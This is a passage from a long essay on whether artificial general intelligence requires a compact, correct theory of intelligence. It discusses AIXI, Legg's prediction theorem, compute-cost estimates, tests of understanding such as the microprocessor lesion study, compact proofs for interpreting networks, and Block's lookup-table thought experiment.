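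The DNA argument is decent evidence that the inborn part of general intelligence can fit into a compact description. We can infer very little from it about how much computing or teaching the system needs afterwards, and nothing about how hard the description is to find. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before evolution produced the human description.

### How many lines of code?

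Carmack said in that 2022 interview that the code for AGI would likely be tens of thousands of lines, not millions, so one person could conceivably write it, unlike a new web browser or operating system. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, and that each would probably fit on the back of an envelope. He suspected that early versions of them were already buried in old papers.

Carmack's view sounds a lot like Deutsch's, but the insights Carmack has in mind work "in concert with GPUs at scale", where GPUs are the chips that train neural networks, and with the data that everybody now has access to. He also expects more work after the breakthrough. Once a program can learn roughly as well as a toddler with severe learning difficulties, he would have a large team of engineers, cognitive scientists and specialists in child development look for the best curriculum, restoring the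 program to an earlier state whenever they wanted to try again. He regards AGI as certain at that point. Both the GPUs and the team would be expensive.

François Chollet, who created a popular deep learning library and the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, gives a lower estimate. The show notes for Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* list a chapter called "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to an automatic summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, he answers that it might take fewer, but that the code would operate on a large knowledge base. His laboratory, Ndea, wants to replace the billions of weights in a network with the shortest symbolic program that explains the data. The same summary puts the chance of immediate success at around 10 to 15 per cent.

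The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a design in which deep learning would first extract reusable building blocks from massive datasets and store them in a growing knowledge base. For a new problem, a network would suggest promising blocks, and a symbolic search would assemble them into a program, much as a software engineer uses existing code. The 10,000 lines would be the code that manages the knowledge base, separate from the knowledge base itself.

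AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network, shows how far a few principles can get without much else. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It tackles ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AlexNot breeds small programs, keeps those that compress the examples best, and uses built-in pattern-matchers to steer the search. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in the second ARC test, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. That is very cheap, and the score is on a par with the top three of 2025, though the comparison is loose because theirs came from a private set of puzzles. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the previous year's winning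 neural network, the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, and they don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

A short program no longer distinguishes Deutsch's view from its main rival, the view that training bigger networks on more data will eventually produce an AGI. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT trains a small language model of the GPT-2 type with about 300 lines of code for the model and another 300 for the training loop, not counting standard libraries. Large companies need far more code, mostly to keep thousands of chips working together. If bigger networks and more data do produce an AGI, the essential code will also be short, but running it will have cost a fortune.

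### One principle or many

Carmack and Chollet both assume that there are only a few ideas to find. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought this was the basic mistake. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described a mind as a large number of simple agents, none of them intelligent, that manage, block and help one another. He wrote that the power of intelligence comes from our vast diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle". On this view, a complete and correct theory of intelligence would have to describe a great many different parts, and building them might take decades.

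The economist Robin Hanson came to a similar conclusion from the history of tools in a 2008 exchange, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools, and that a team with such tools might improve very quickly. By 1968 his group could show an audience a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Engelbart had the right key ideas earlier than almost anybody, and Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped him much. Most tools, he says, also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users.

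Hanson was talking about tools in general, and AGI may be an exception. A computer mouse can't work out how to improve itself. A program that could create explanations might find the thousands of small insights on its own, in which case its makers would need only the first few. Yudkowsky argued something similar in the debate. He thought human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't largely because of how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. This is a reasonable reply, but the machine would still have to do the work of finding the remaining insights.

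Yudkowsky has since argued for general principles of intelligence with Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), from the book's website, points out that a bee's brain is specialised for building hives and can't also build dams. Human brains could have had a separate region for each thing we make. Instead, more or less the same genes that let people chip hand axes gave us brains that went on to invent nuclear reactors, so the essay concludes that evolution must have found some regularity that works again and again. It adds that science has already found a few of the principles, including Solomonoff's preference for shorter programs.

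An experiment on ferrets provides some direct evidence for a general method in the brain. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rerouted nerves in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals learned to use that part to respond to light, so it can evidently handle more than sound. But ferrets don't create explanations, so this general method can't be the one Deutsch is looking for.

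Minsky could accept most of this. A system can do many things by using many mechanisms, provided they combine well. A well-stocked kitchen can produce dishes that nobody had in mind when they bought the pans, but that doesn't show that all cooking relies on one principle. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly grants that the machinery behind one behaviour in a language model might occur in a thousand different places.

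Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there are compact principles, AGI might still be expensive to build, and a correct theory might only explain why. Carmack's comparison of two kinds of power station illustrates this. Nuclear fission is so simple, he says, that you more or less put two rocks together and they get hot, while fusion needs an immensely complicated machine to do the same job. Physicists have understood how fusion powers the stars since the late 1930s, but they still can't generate power from it profitably on Earth.

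In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept trying to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but later lost to general methods, above all search and learning, that used ever more computing power. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, and should instead build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

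So Sutton agrees with Minsky about what is in a mind and is closer to Deutsch about what its makers have to write. He disagrees with Deutsch about the hardware, since he credits the success of general methods to their ability to use a lot of computing. One can object that general methods differ enormously in how well they use it, and that people had to invent the good ones. Sutton's history shows that building in knowledge of chess is a poor use of effort, but not that working on better ideas about learning would be.

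### AIXI

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a well-known attempt to write down general intelligence as a single principle. AIXI is an ideal agent that interacts with an unknown world in steps. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible up to some final step m.

AIXI doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every program that could be generating its experiences. It uses the same weights as Solomonoff induction, giving a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). Then it works out which action leads to the most reward on average over all those possible worlds, assuming that it goes on choosing in the same way later. If aᵢ is the action at step i, rᵢ the reward and eᵢ the observation and reward together, the action at step k is

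aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q that would produce exactly the experiences e₁…eₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ. It gives the weight of a possible future, and the square bracket gives the reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the last step, averaging over what the world might do and choosing the agent's best action.

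For example, suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit everything it has seen. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The other is 13 bits long and predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. The shorter program gets eight times the weight. Left therefore scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program predicted 9 for right, AIXI would go right.

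No computer can run this, any more than it can run Solomonoff induction, because some of the infinitely many programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Hutter therefore defined a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each of them t units of time per step. This one is computable. Its running time per step is about

t × 2^l

so a limit of 300 bits, enough for some 38 characters of ordinary text, already means about 10⁹⁰ programs. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

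Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a version of AIXI that can run on a real computer. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit from the last few, and they sampled possible futures at random instead of calculating them all. Without being told any rules, the agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, some small mazes and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the board. It played the smaller games well and improved at Pac-Man without mastering it. This was an achievement for one program in 2011, but the agent was far less capable than the one the equation describes. That was largely because of the shortcuts that made it possible to run, since an agent that predicts only from its most recent experiences can't represent most of the world.

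Deutsch wouldn't accept AIXI as the theory he wants, because its goal comes from outside, as rewards, and he thinks an AGI would choose its own goals. AIXI also has faults that don't depend on his philosophy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the weights depend on the programming language used to measure length, and that a perverse choice of language can make AIXI behave very stupidly. But even if AIXI is exactly right, it didn't make AGI cheap to build, because it defines the best action and gives no practical way to compute it.

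The theory Deutsch asks for might have the same problem. It would define which algorithms can create explanations, but the ones we can easily write might all take longer than the age of the universe to run. He has a good reason to hope otherwise, because he wants the theory to explain how brains do it, and brains are fast enough and use about 20 watts.

### Legg's theorem

A theory less ambitious than AIXI might be just as elegant and also usable by a computer, but there are limits to this, at least for prediction. Shane Legg, who studied under Hutter and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved this in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

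Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate, and defines the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It has *learned* the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no mistakes. He proves that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

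The proof is short. Take any predictor p you like and build a sequence to spite it: at each step, run p on the digits so far and write down the opposite of its guess. If p always guesses that the last digit will repeat, and starts by guessing 0, the spiteful sequence goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A child would see the pattern, but p gets every digit wrong. Now ask how complex this sequence is. A program for it needs only a copy of p and an instruction to do the opposite, so

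complexity of the sequence ≤ complexity of p + c

where c is a small constant. If p can learn everything up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n. So p's own complexity must be more than n − c. A simple predictor always leaves some fairly simple sequence that it can't learn.

Legg also showed that predictors of roughly the necessary complexity exist. But beyond some level of complexity, no given formal system can prove that any particular predictor has this power, for reasons related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. So there are extremely general predictors whose generality we could never prove.

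The theorem undermines the hope that one page of mathematics will give us a practical universal learner, but it is a much weaker objection to Deutsch's position. It requires a predictor to succeed on every sequence up to the complexity limit, including those constructed to make it fail, and people certainly can't do that either. An AGI only needs to cope with the world we live in, where what happens next doesn't usually depend on what we predict, except sometimes when other people are involved. The theorem also allows small programs to learn a great deal. A 40-megabyte program can have a complexity of about 330 million bits, and the theorem doesn't rule out its learning every sequence of nearly that complexity. So although a tiny program can't be a universal learner, there is plenty of room for a small one to have general intelligence.

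### What today's costs show

In 2026 the largest American technology companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it on data centres for AI, whereas a child learns to talk on the energy from ordinary food. The argument that this spending shows nobody has a correct theory of intelligence depends on the premise that such a theory would make AGI cheap to build, which is the claim in dispute. Fusion and AIXI both show how that premise could be false.

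The spending is also a poor measure of what one AGI would cost. Much of it pays for answering questions from hundreds of millions of users and for failed experiments. A company that discovered how to run an AGI on a laptop might well buy more chips, to run a million copies.

A better estimate starts from the brain. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed several ways of working this out and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, with plausible figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds. At the middle figure, growing up takes

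10¹⁵ × 5.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

which is only about twice what OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Renting that much computing costs very roughly a million dollars, or anything from ten thousand to a hundred million across Carlsmith's range. So if somebody knew how to make a computer learn as efficiently as a brain does, one AGI would probably be cheap by the standards of the industry, and possibly by the standards of a university department. This is a better argument for Deutsch's expectation than the one from DNA. It still depends on a large "if", because a theory of how brains create explanations might not come with an efficient way of doing it on chips that work nothing like neurons.

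Costs have been falling without a correct theory of intelligence. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing needed to predict text to a given standard about every eight months, with a margin of error from five months to fourteen. At the eight-month rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about thirty thousand dollars in ten years. So a high price now doesn't show that only a theory of intelligence could bring it down. The savings also don't show that AGI is on the way, because they come from making something programs can already do cheaper. If predicting text never leads to new explanations, reducing its cost won't bring AGI closer.

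The source of the efficiency gains also bears on Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements one at a time on small models and could account for very little of the total gain. They concluded that most of it came from a single change, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. That looks more like one big idea than thousands of small insights, although its full benefit appeared only on very expensive hardware. Researchers at Google designed the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation, and did not derive it from a theory of intelligence.

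## What it means to understand intelligence, and how understanding is tested

The Google researchers who designed the transformer knew how to set up a network so that it would learn to translate and would train quickly on the chips they had. They couldn't have said how any particular network, once trained, would go about translating a sentence. Someone who claims to understand intelligence might have in mind any of these:

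- the procedure that produces a machine, such as a training program and its data
- the particular machine that comes out, with whatever weights it has
- intelligence in general, meaning whatever makes some systems generally intelligent and others not

The IBM engineers who wrote Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew a great deal about the procedure and the machine. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they could have said exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. They wouldn't have put in a part without knowing what it did.

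From all this, Deep Blue's engineers learned very little about intelligence in general. Kasparov could also learn a new card game, hold a conversation and write a book about the match, and nothing in Deep Blue's numbers helps explain how. The engineers did show that a machine can beat the best human chess player without being generally intelligent. That is mostly a fact about chess, but it was worth knowing because Douglas Hofstadter had speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence.

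An AGI would be more informative than Deep Blue, because it would be an example of general intelligence. Somebody who knew what every number in an AGI meant would know one complete way of being generally intelligent. But they might still not know which features mattered, which a theory of general intelligence would have to explain. Half of the machine might do nothing useful, or a completely different design might work just as well, and a full description of one machine can't settle either question.

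### Marr's three levels

Even a single machine can be understood in more than one way. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, summarise a scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who both worked on vision, outlined in 1982. It has three levels, which a shop till can illustrate:

- The computational level is the problem the machine solves. A till adds prices, and adding is the right operation because the customer should owe the same amount whatever order the goods come in.
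- The algorithmic level is the method. The till might add the digits from right to left and carry.
- The implementation level is the physical means, which could be cogs in an old till and transistors in a new one.

Someone can understand a system at one level without understanding it at the others. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner. Quantum physics governs all of its atoms, but a person who asks how a differential works wants an explanation of the gears.

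AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a theory at the computational level with no practical algorithm for carrying it out. The makers of a trained network, by contrast, know the objective they trained it to meet and every multiplication the chips perform, but they know much less about the algorithm those multiplications carry out.

Deep Blue's engineers understood their program at all three levels, so understanding one machine that way isn't enough for a theory of intelligence in general. It may not be necessary either. If many different algorithms can produce general intelligence, the theory will mostly describe the problem they all solve and what any successful method must include.

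### Explaining, predicting, controlling and making

People can't tell whether they understand something just by how sure they feel. *Understanding Physics* (2021) recounts an argument by the philosopher J. D. Trout that scientists throughout history have felt sure they understood things when their explanations were wrong. So we need tests, and Bieger and Thórisson propose four in *Evaluating Understanding*. They meant the tests for machines, but the tests work equally well on people. Most of their examples come from electronic circuits, where a wire carries either 0 or 1.

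- *Explaining* is saying why this happened and not that. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose input A has been 1 all along, input B has just become 1, and the output changes from 0 to 1. Both inputs were necessary, but a good explanation of the change picks out B.
- *Predicting* is working out unknown states from known ones. It can run backwards in time as well as forwards: if an AND gate's output is 1, both inputs must have been 1.
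- *Controlling* is bringing about a chosen result. The task might be to set one wire to 1 before a deadline while keeping another at 0 throughout. Repair is a case of control in which the chosen result is that the thing works again.
- *Making* is producing a new instance, preferably from different parts. An OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Someone who understands it can build one out of an AND gate and three NOT gates, which swap 0 and 1, because

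A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

People often have one of these abilities without another. Sailors had usable tide tables before anybody could explain the tides, and most drivers can control a car without being able to explain how the engine works. Historians may explain a past war very well, but they can't prevent it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* concludes that control can't be the ultimate criterion of understanding, since we can't intervene in the past and lack the means to intervene in much of the present.

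Bieger and Thórisson accept that something without understanding might pass some of the tests, but think it unlikely to pass them all. That seems right for circuits but is less certain for AGI, because a laboratory with a working AGI could, without understanding it, make another, steer it fairly well, forecast its exam results from past trends, and have it write an explanation for staff to memorize. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, warn that an assessor may mistake rehearsed answers for understanding. The best protection is to ask about cases nobody rehearsed. Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking a tennis player how to play in microgravity, a question that's very hard to answer sensibly without understanding both tennis and microgravity.

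Their version of the making test is also less literal than it sounds. They want a model that leaves no aspect of the thing unexplained, and they take this to be what Feynman meant. They don't expect an astronomer to build a solar system, for example. On that reading, making something requires explaining it fully, so having a machine that works for unknown reasons would not be enough to pass.

### Consequences without calculation

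A student can put numbers into an equation and get the right answer without knowing why it's right. *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2005) proposed a criterion that separates this student from someone who understands. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations", as de Regt worded it in a later book (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*).

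Heating a sealed jar of air makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Anyone who can reason like this meets the criterion for understanding the molecular theory of gases. A person who can only calculate the new pressure from the formula pV = nRT may not meet it, even if the answer is precise.

The criterion depends on context because it depends on scientists' skills, which change. Kelvin's demand for a mechanical model suited physicists of his generation but became hopeless once physicists had to deal with quantum mechanics. The criterion is also only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible in some other way.

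de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, takes a further and more disputed step. He holds that the crucial condition for understanding a phenomenon is the intelligibility of the theory, and not its truth. This has the advantage of allowing for idealised theories, such as one that treats molecules as tiny billiard balls. But *Understanding Physics* sides with those who think that genuine understanding needs a correct or nearly correct explanation. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related complaint. De Regt also requires an explanation to fit the evidence and be consistent, but a just-so story made up after the event can manage both. The reviewer adds that de Regt is willing to say that, in some contexts, the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole. By the same reasoning, a high exam mark could sometimes explain a pupil's ability, which would make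 intelligence very easy to understand.

AIXI does surprisingly well by de Regt and Dieks' criterion, since people can see that it will favour simple hypotheses even though nobody can run it. That doesn't show that it fits the evidence about actual people and machines. The trend that larger networks predict text better also has an obvious qualitative consequence, that an even larger network will probably predict it better still. But we can't tell from the trend what new abilities that network will have.

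The important consequence to draw from a theory of general intelligence is which systems are intelligent. Deutsch asks for this when he demands a theory that can distinguish intelligent algorithms from others without running them.

### Learning from a model nobody can see into

Makers who can't explain their network might still learn about intelligence from it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2019), the philosopher Sullivan argues that the main limit on what we can understand with a network's help is a lack of evidence connecting the network to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than its complexity or opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

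Sullivan discusses a network that predicts medical problems, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, more accurately than its competitors but is also more opaque. On her view, doctors who want to use it to understand disease should worry less about the weights than about whether the patterns it uses are related to the causes of disease. Skin cancer is an easier case because doctors already have good evidence that dangerous moles look different from harmless ones. A network that sorts photographs of moles could therefore teach them something about which differences matter.

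Critics have replied that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding. If understanding a disease means being able to explain it, someone has to state what the network has detected, and a prediction alone doesn't do that. In later work, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, rather than its inner details. That is sensible, but finding those features in a large network usually requires looking inside it. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mainly about how far inside the network people have to look.

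In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan notes that data drive trained networks, whereas a theory or hypothesis drives a traditional model. This probably makes the link between a network and its subject harder to establish, because the builder of a traditional model starts with an idea of why it should resemble its subject. A trained network comes with no such idea, so until researchers supply one, it shows at most how its subject could work.

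*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes a difficulty that could be especially serious for the study of intelligence. Sometimes scientists can translate a model's output into scientific concepts only by assuming a theory of the subject they hoped to learn about. Suppose researchers find a group of weights that matters whenever an AGI comes up with a good explanation. They would need a theory of how explanations come about before they could identify it as the part that makes conjectures or the part that criticises them. General techniques for making networks more interpretable may not help much with this.

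Understanding intelligence requires more than a well-supported explanation, because people must also understand that explanation. Zhu and colleagues, who cite both Sullivan and de Regt, treat evidential support and human understanding as separate questions. An AGI might write a correct theory of intelligence that no person could follow.

### Could a biologist fix a radio?

Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, proposed repair as a test of understanding in his humorous essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He was puzzled that his field, which was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, seemed to understand less as it learned more. He imagined applying its methods to a problem with a known solution, a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

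The biologists in Lazebnik's story get a grant, buy a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and study the ones that malfunction. Someone finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory discovers a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until a third researcher finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

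An engineer would presumably say that the radio has two aerials for different wavebands. The biologists know which parts are necessary and when, but they have missed this explanation.

Biologists can still repair a radio when a part is visibly burnt, by replacing it with a good one. But if several adjustable parts are slightly out of tune, nothing looks wrong, and swapping parts will help only by luck. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman could fix such a radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits, while biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with arrows.

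Repair is a good test of understanding only if the examiner chooses the fault carefully, since a burnt part is too easy to spot. Repair also tests knowledge of a particular kind of machine, so someone who can fix any transistor radio may know little about communication in general.

### The microprocessor

Jonas and Kording took Lazebnik's idea further and ran the experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors (not counting about a thousand simpler ones that the team had to infer). That was enough for a simulation that runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment, which is the kind of data neuroscientists would love to have about a brain.

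Electrical engineers know what a satisfying account of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by having its arithmetic unit add two stored numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like that account.

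In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated three games running on a chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. One of their methods was to damage the chip, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain injuries. They forced each transistor on permanently, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game.

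| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stops all three games | 1,560 |
| Stops two games | 200 |
| Stops one game | 186 |
| Stops none | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

The transistors on the chip make up simple circuits such as adders, and none has anything to do with Donkey Kong in particular. The 186 transistors that stopped a single game did so because that game happened to need a certain circuit at start-up and the others didn't. A researcher might announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor", but with a different set of games, different transistors would have looked special.

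Other methods went wrong in other ways:

- A statistical analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.
- Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as some brain cells respond to what an animal sees. None of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness.
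- Averaging the activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms that looked a lot like brain waves, but they were by-products that revealed little about how information flowed.
- A method for inferring which regions influence which got some connections right. It also missed an obvious one during Pitfall.
- Boiling down the activity of all the transistors to six patterns did pick out the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. This was real information about the chip, but it said little about how the chip processes anything.

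*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had already imagined much the same outcome for a hundred computers damaged with hammers. The actual experiment is more persuasive than either story because nobody could choose the results, but it covered only one chip. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that the damage would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly what code was running. They also used the methods naively on purpose, whereas a good neuroscientist would combine several.

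The simulation itself is just as relevant to AGI. Someone with the wiring diagram could predict everything the chip does, interfere with it at will and manufacture a perfect copy, all without knowing that it contains an adder. So a person could predict, control and make a 6502 without being able to explain it, at least if "making" includes copying. Jonas and Kording thought the most obvious help would have come from better theories. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

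### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how well people understand a trained network. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it works without trying every possible input. The shorter the proof, and the better the performance it guarantees, the more they must know.

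Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The researchers worked out one network's method by examining its weights, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. Each network gives every number a share of its attention that rises steeply with the number's size, then copies the number with the largest share. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and therefore about 40 times as much as a number three smaller.

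A proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is a run of that calculation on one network's weights, which gives a number b such that

true accuracy ≥ b

Nearly all of the proof's length is calculation, so the provers measure that length by the number of arithmetic operations. Wherever they don't know what a part of the network contributes, they have to assume the worst case.

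Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each network, and the averages for four of them show the pattern. The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, given what the proof assumes about its structure.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
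| Use the division into separate pathways | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

Knowing how the network divides into pathways makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the whole interpretation makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but the guarantee gets much weaker, because the interpretation is only approximately true and the proof must assume the worst case for everything it leaves out.

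The difference between the last two rows shows how a little knowledge can tighten a guarantee. Suppose two quantities depend on the same setting. In one position they are 0 and 10, and in the other 10 and 0, so their sum is always 10. Taking the worst case of each separately guarantees only 0 + 0 = 0. Someone who knows that both depend on the setting can add them before looking for the worst case, and gets 10. A version of this method roughly doubled the guarantee.

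A proof's length alone is a poor measure of understanding. A one-line proof can show that accuracy is at least zero, and a long proof that tries every input gives a perfect guarantee, but neither shows how the network works. The useful comparison is between proofs of similar length, where the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the interpretation more closely.

The method's biggest problem is accounting for how small errors combine. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of a network separately, each error was small, but assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way made the guarantee worthless. In practice such errors mostly don't combine that way, and there may be no short explanation why. The proofs also gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

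Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since worked on the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for grading explanations of networks, however researchers arrived at them, because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together. This seems sensible, since people who have spent months studying a network tend to like their own explanation, and that preference doesn't affect whether a proof holds.

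Extending the method to an AGI would be very hard. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces and inputs 1,000 word-pieces long has around 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a proof could check almost none of them one by one and would have to rely on the explanation instead. A proof of performance also needs an exact definition of success, which faster computers can't provide. "Give the largest number" is exact, but nobody has a comparable definition for general intelligence.

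### What the tests would ask about intelligence

Somebody who claims to understand intelligence in general would have to explain why people can do things that gorillas and Deep Blue can't, without just giving the ability another name. They should also be able to work out roughly, without a computer, what their theory implies about unfamiliar cases, as de Regt and Dieks would want. An adequate theory should help them judge, for example, whether a person who could form no new memories would still be generally intelligent, or whether a machine that could criticise ideas but never think of any would be.

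We could test prediction by giving the claimant ten designs that nobody has run and asking which will be generally intelligent. They wouldn't have to say what the machines will think, just as a physicist doesn't have to know where each molecule in the jar will go. Some of the designs should be of a kind for which no trend exists, so that the claimant can't pass just by extending one.

For the repair test, the examiner would misadjust an AGI slightly, so that every part looked normal but it could no longer come up with new explanations. Retraining it or restoring a backup wouldn't count as a repair, because either would replace the faulty system without locating the fault. A stricter examiner might ask for a change to one ability without affecting the others.

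The making test should require the claimant to build a second AGI that works differently from the first, like the OR gate made from other gates. Running the same training program again would show only that the claimant knows the procedure. The examiner would also have to supply the chips and data, since a claimant who understands intelligence might not be able to afford them.

A proof would be the strictest test, because the claimant would have to define general intelligence exactly before proving that anything has it. The other tests let an examiner judge case by case, but the examiner then needs a way to tell whether a given machine is generally intelligent.

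## How anyone would know that a machine is an AGI

The obvious way to tell is to watch what the machine does, which is how we judge our neighbours' intelligence. The Turing test applies this method to machines, but such a test is only as reliable as its judge. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block points out that a judge may be prejudiced against an intelligent machine with an odd style, or may be gullible. His example of gullibility involves a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and replied with something like "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It took only about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

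Block therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that we could say exactly which replies are sensible, and that we would call a machine intelligent if it could reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then describes a machine that meets this standard but, in his view, "has the intelligence of a toaster".

### Block's lookup machine

People can type only so many words in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a very large team that lists all those in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the personality consistent, the team might write whatever his Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine then works like this:

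1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

It continues this way until the hour is up. If the judge asks for a pun, the machine may produce a very good one, but only because somebody on the team thought of it and wrote it down.

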